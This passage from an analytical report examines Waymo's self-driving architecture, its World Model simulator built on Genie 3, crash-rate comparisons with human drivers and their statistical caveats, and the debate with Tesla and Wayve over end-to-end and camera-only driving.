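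If a hint takes two seconds to arrive, a car at 15 m/s covers 30 m in that time. That is soon enough for a fire 150 m ahead, but if a child runs out 20 m ahead, the encoder and decoder have to respond without the hint. A hint about the officer may be out of date when it arrives, because a wave can turn into a stop signal within a second. Waymo has not published the delay or explained what happens when a hint conflicts with the faster network's output.

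The car also has to remember the instruction if something hides the officer, as in the crash that led to one of Waymo's November 2026 recalls.

### The Waymo World Model

In February 2026, Waymo presented the Waymo World Model, which generates camera and lidar data for its simulator. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied set of videos to generate interactive 3D environments. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce lidar data in the form its own sensors record.

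Waymo says that most driving simulators learn only from a company's road recordings. The general videos are meant to cover what the fleet has never encountered, and Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way. This could make the simulator less likely to share the planner's gaps. However, ordinary video contains no lidar measurements, so the model has to infer what the lidar would record for an elephant. Waymo probably has few real measurements to compare with the result.

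Generated camera and lidar data have to agree. *Apollo World* (2026), which describes another driving simulator, points out that discrepancies between sensors can change what the driving software perceives and does next. If the generated images show a pedestrian where the generated lidar shows an empty road, the car may respond to a conflict that its real sensors would not produce. Lidar data also contains distances directly, which avoids the errors of calculating them from generated pixels. However, the camera and lidar data can agree and still both be wrong. Waymo's cars also use radar, which the February post does not list among the model's outputs.

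Engineers can control the simulation in three ways:

| Control | What engineers can change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Driving actions | The ego vehicle's movements | Go ahead where the real car yielded |
| Scene layout | Roads, traffic lights and other road users | Add a car that cuts in |
| Text | Weather, time of day or the whole scene | Turn a sunny drive into a snowy one |

Layout control lets engineers specify where each road user goes. The simulator can then use these explicit positions to check for collisions, whereas Drive-WM has to detect road users in its generated images. This works only if the generated images and lidar data match the layout. If the layout contains a cyclist but the model fails to draw her, the simulator will count it as a collision when the car hits her, even though she never appeared in the sensor data.

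Waymo can also change the ego vehicle's route in simulation. Methods that reconstruct a recorded street in 3D break down when the new route is too different from the original, because the recording lacks some of what the sensors would capture on the new route. The World Model generates the missing parts, which may look right but be wrong about, for instance, whether someone was standing behind a parked van.

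Another feature converts dashcam footage into camera and lidar data. Waymo demonstrates it with scenic drives, but it could be more useful with footage of other people's crashes, since the outcome would be known. A more efficient version of the model generates longer scenes, such as two cars negotiating a narrow lane. Like Wayve and Tesla, Waymo has not published how often its simulated outcomes match real ones.

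One of the February examples shows a street submerged in flood water. The flood that led to a Waymo recall came two months later. Such a scene is of little use for testing unless the simulator also models the way deep water moves a car and the test counts driving into the water as a failure.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo's latest safety figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. The rates are crashes per million miles:

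| Outcome | Human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | −95% |

The human rates come from police reports in the areas where Waymo operates. They cover passenger vehicles and exclude freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and it counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

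About 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for them. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The figure for serious injuries has no such adjustment, but it is based on only three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. Allowing for chance in Waymo's count, the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough for a reliable comparison.

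The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group, reached a similar conclusion from older data. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police and found 68% fewer per mile than for human drivers. The injury crash rate was 81% lower. For all the crashes counted, the reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher.

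This is strong evidence that Waymo's service is safer than average human driving on the streets it covers, but it does not show that using explicit objects is the reason. Waymo's cars also have lidar, radar and detailed maps, and staff can give them information remotely. The company chooses where they operate, and the current cities get little snow. The cars also don't get drunk or tired, as some of the human drivers in the comparison did.

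The largest reduction in injury crashes was at intersections, where Waymo had 15 and human drivers would have had 404. Good forecasts of crossing traffic may have helped, but never running a red light would also have reduced these crashes.

The figures also combine many versions of the software. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) gives a total of more than 170 million miles up to December 2025, when Waymo described its current design, so at most about 100 million of the 271 million miles came later. In *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University told Yoshida that a Waymo robotaxi rebuilt around end-to-end AI would be "a completely different vehicle", and that claims that the existing safety data carried over would be suspect. He said this before Waymo's December post and did not know what Waymo was using.

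Waymo could isolate the effect of the object list by running the same software with and without it in simulation, keeping the sensors and maps the same, but it has not published such a test. Comparing companies would not work, because IIHS found that only Waymo published its driverless mileage. Tesla has since given a total of 380,000 driverless miles, according to Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026). At the human rate in the table, that distance would produce 0.08 serious-injury crashes, so having none would not show that Tesla's cars are safe.

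### The case for end-to-end and camera-only driving

Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy argues in *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* that the connection between perception and planning in a modular system can be "very lossy". In one example, a puddle covers the car's side of a two-way road, and the car has to enter the oncoming lane to avoid it. Engineers would struggle to write a rule that weighs the puddle against the oncoming lane, but a network can learn the trade-off from human drivers. In another example, a car ahead starts to spin towards a barrier. Tesla's software brakes at about 4 m/s² before the spinning car hits the barrier and bounces back into the lane. A forecast that extended the spinning car's current velocity would have missed the bounce.

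Waymo's embeddings address much of this objection, since they can give the decoder information about a puddle that has no box. The objection may still apply to the validation layer. If that layer checks only objects and traffic laws, it could approve driving through the puddle and reject the safer path around it.

Tesla's network can also output objects and occupancy. Elluswamy says these outputs help engineers interpret the network and give some assurance of safety, but that only the control actions matter in the car. In Waymo's cars, a separate check can overrule the planner. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that purely end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Waymo has not published the comparison behind that statement.

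The choice of sensors is a separate question, because software can detect objects with cameras alone and an end-to-end network can take lidar data as input. Elon Musk has argued that adding radar makes a car less safe because the sensors can give conflicting readings. According to Electrek, he conceded in 2021 that vision with high-resolution radar would be better than vision alone.

Dolgov accepts that cameras can roughly match human driving and are reasonable for driver assistance. Electrek reports that he argues camera-based safety stops improving too early for a car that has to be much better than a human. He showed an example from a dust storm in Phoenix, where the camera recorded almost nothing but the lidar detected a pedestrian at the roadside. Waymo selected this example, so it shows that lidar can be decisive but not how often it is. If the camera misses a pedestrian, a model that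 relies on it can't predict what the pedestrian will do, whether it forecasts object boxes or video.

Wayve also objects to detailed maps. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, argues that one large network generalises better and can drive in hundreds of cities without such maps. Waymo replies that its cars treat the map as one more input, and that having it helps in poor visibility and leaves more computing power for whatever has changed.

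Waymo has a commercial interest in this debate. Axios notes that the safety standards Waymo wants for the industry favour a company with years of testing and driving data, and that rapid progress in AI could still prove its rivals right. Understanding AI argues that both sides exaggerate their differences. It says Waymo's system would closely resemble Tesla's and Wayve's without the sensor fusion encoder, and that Wayve's diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system" whose workings Wayve has not explained.
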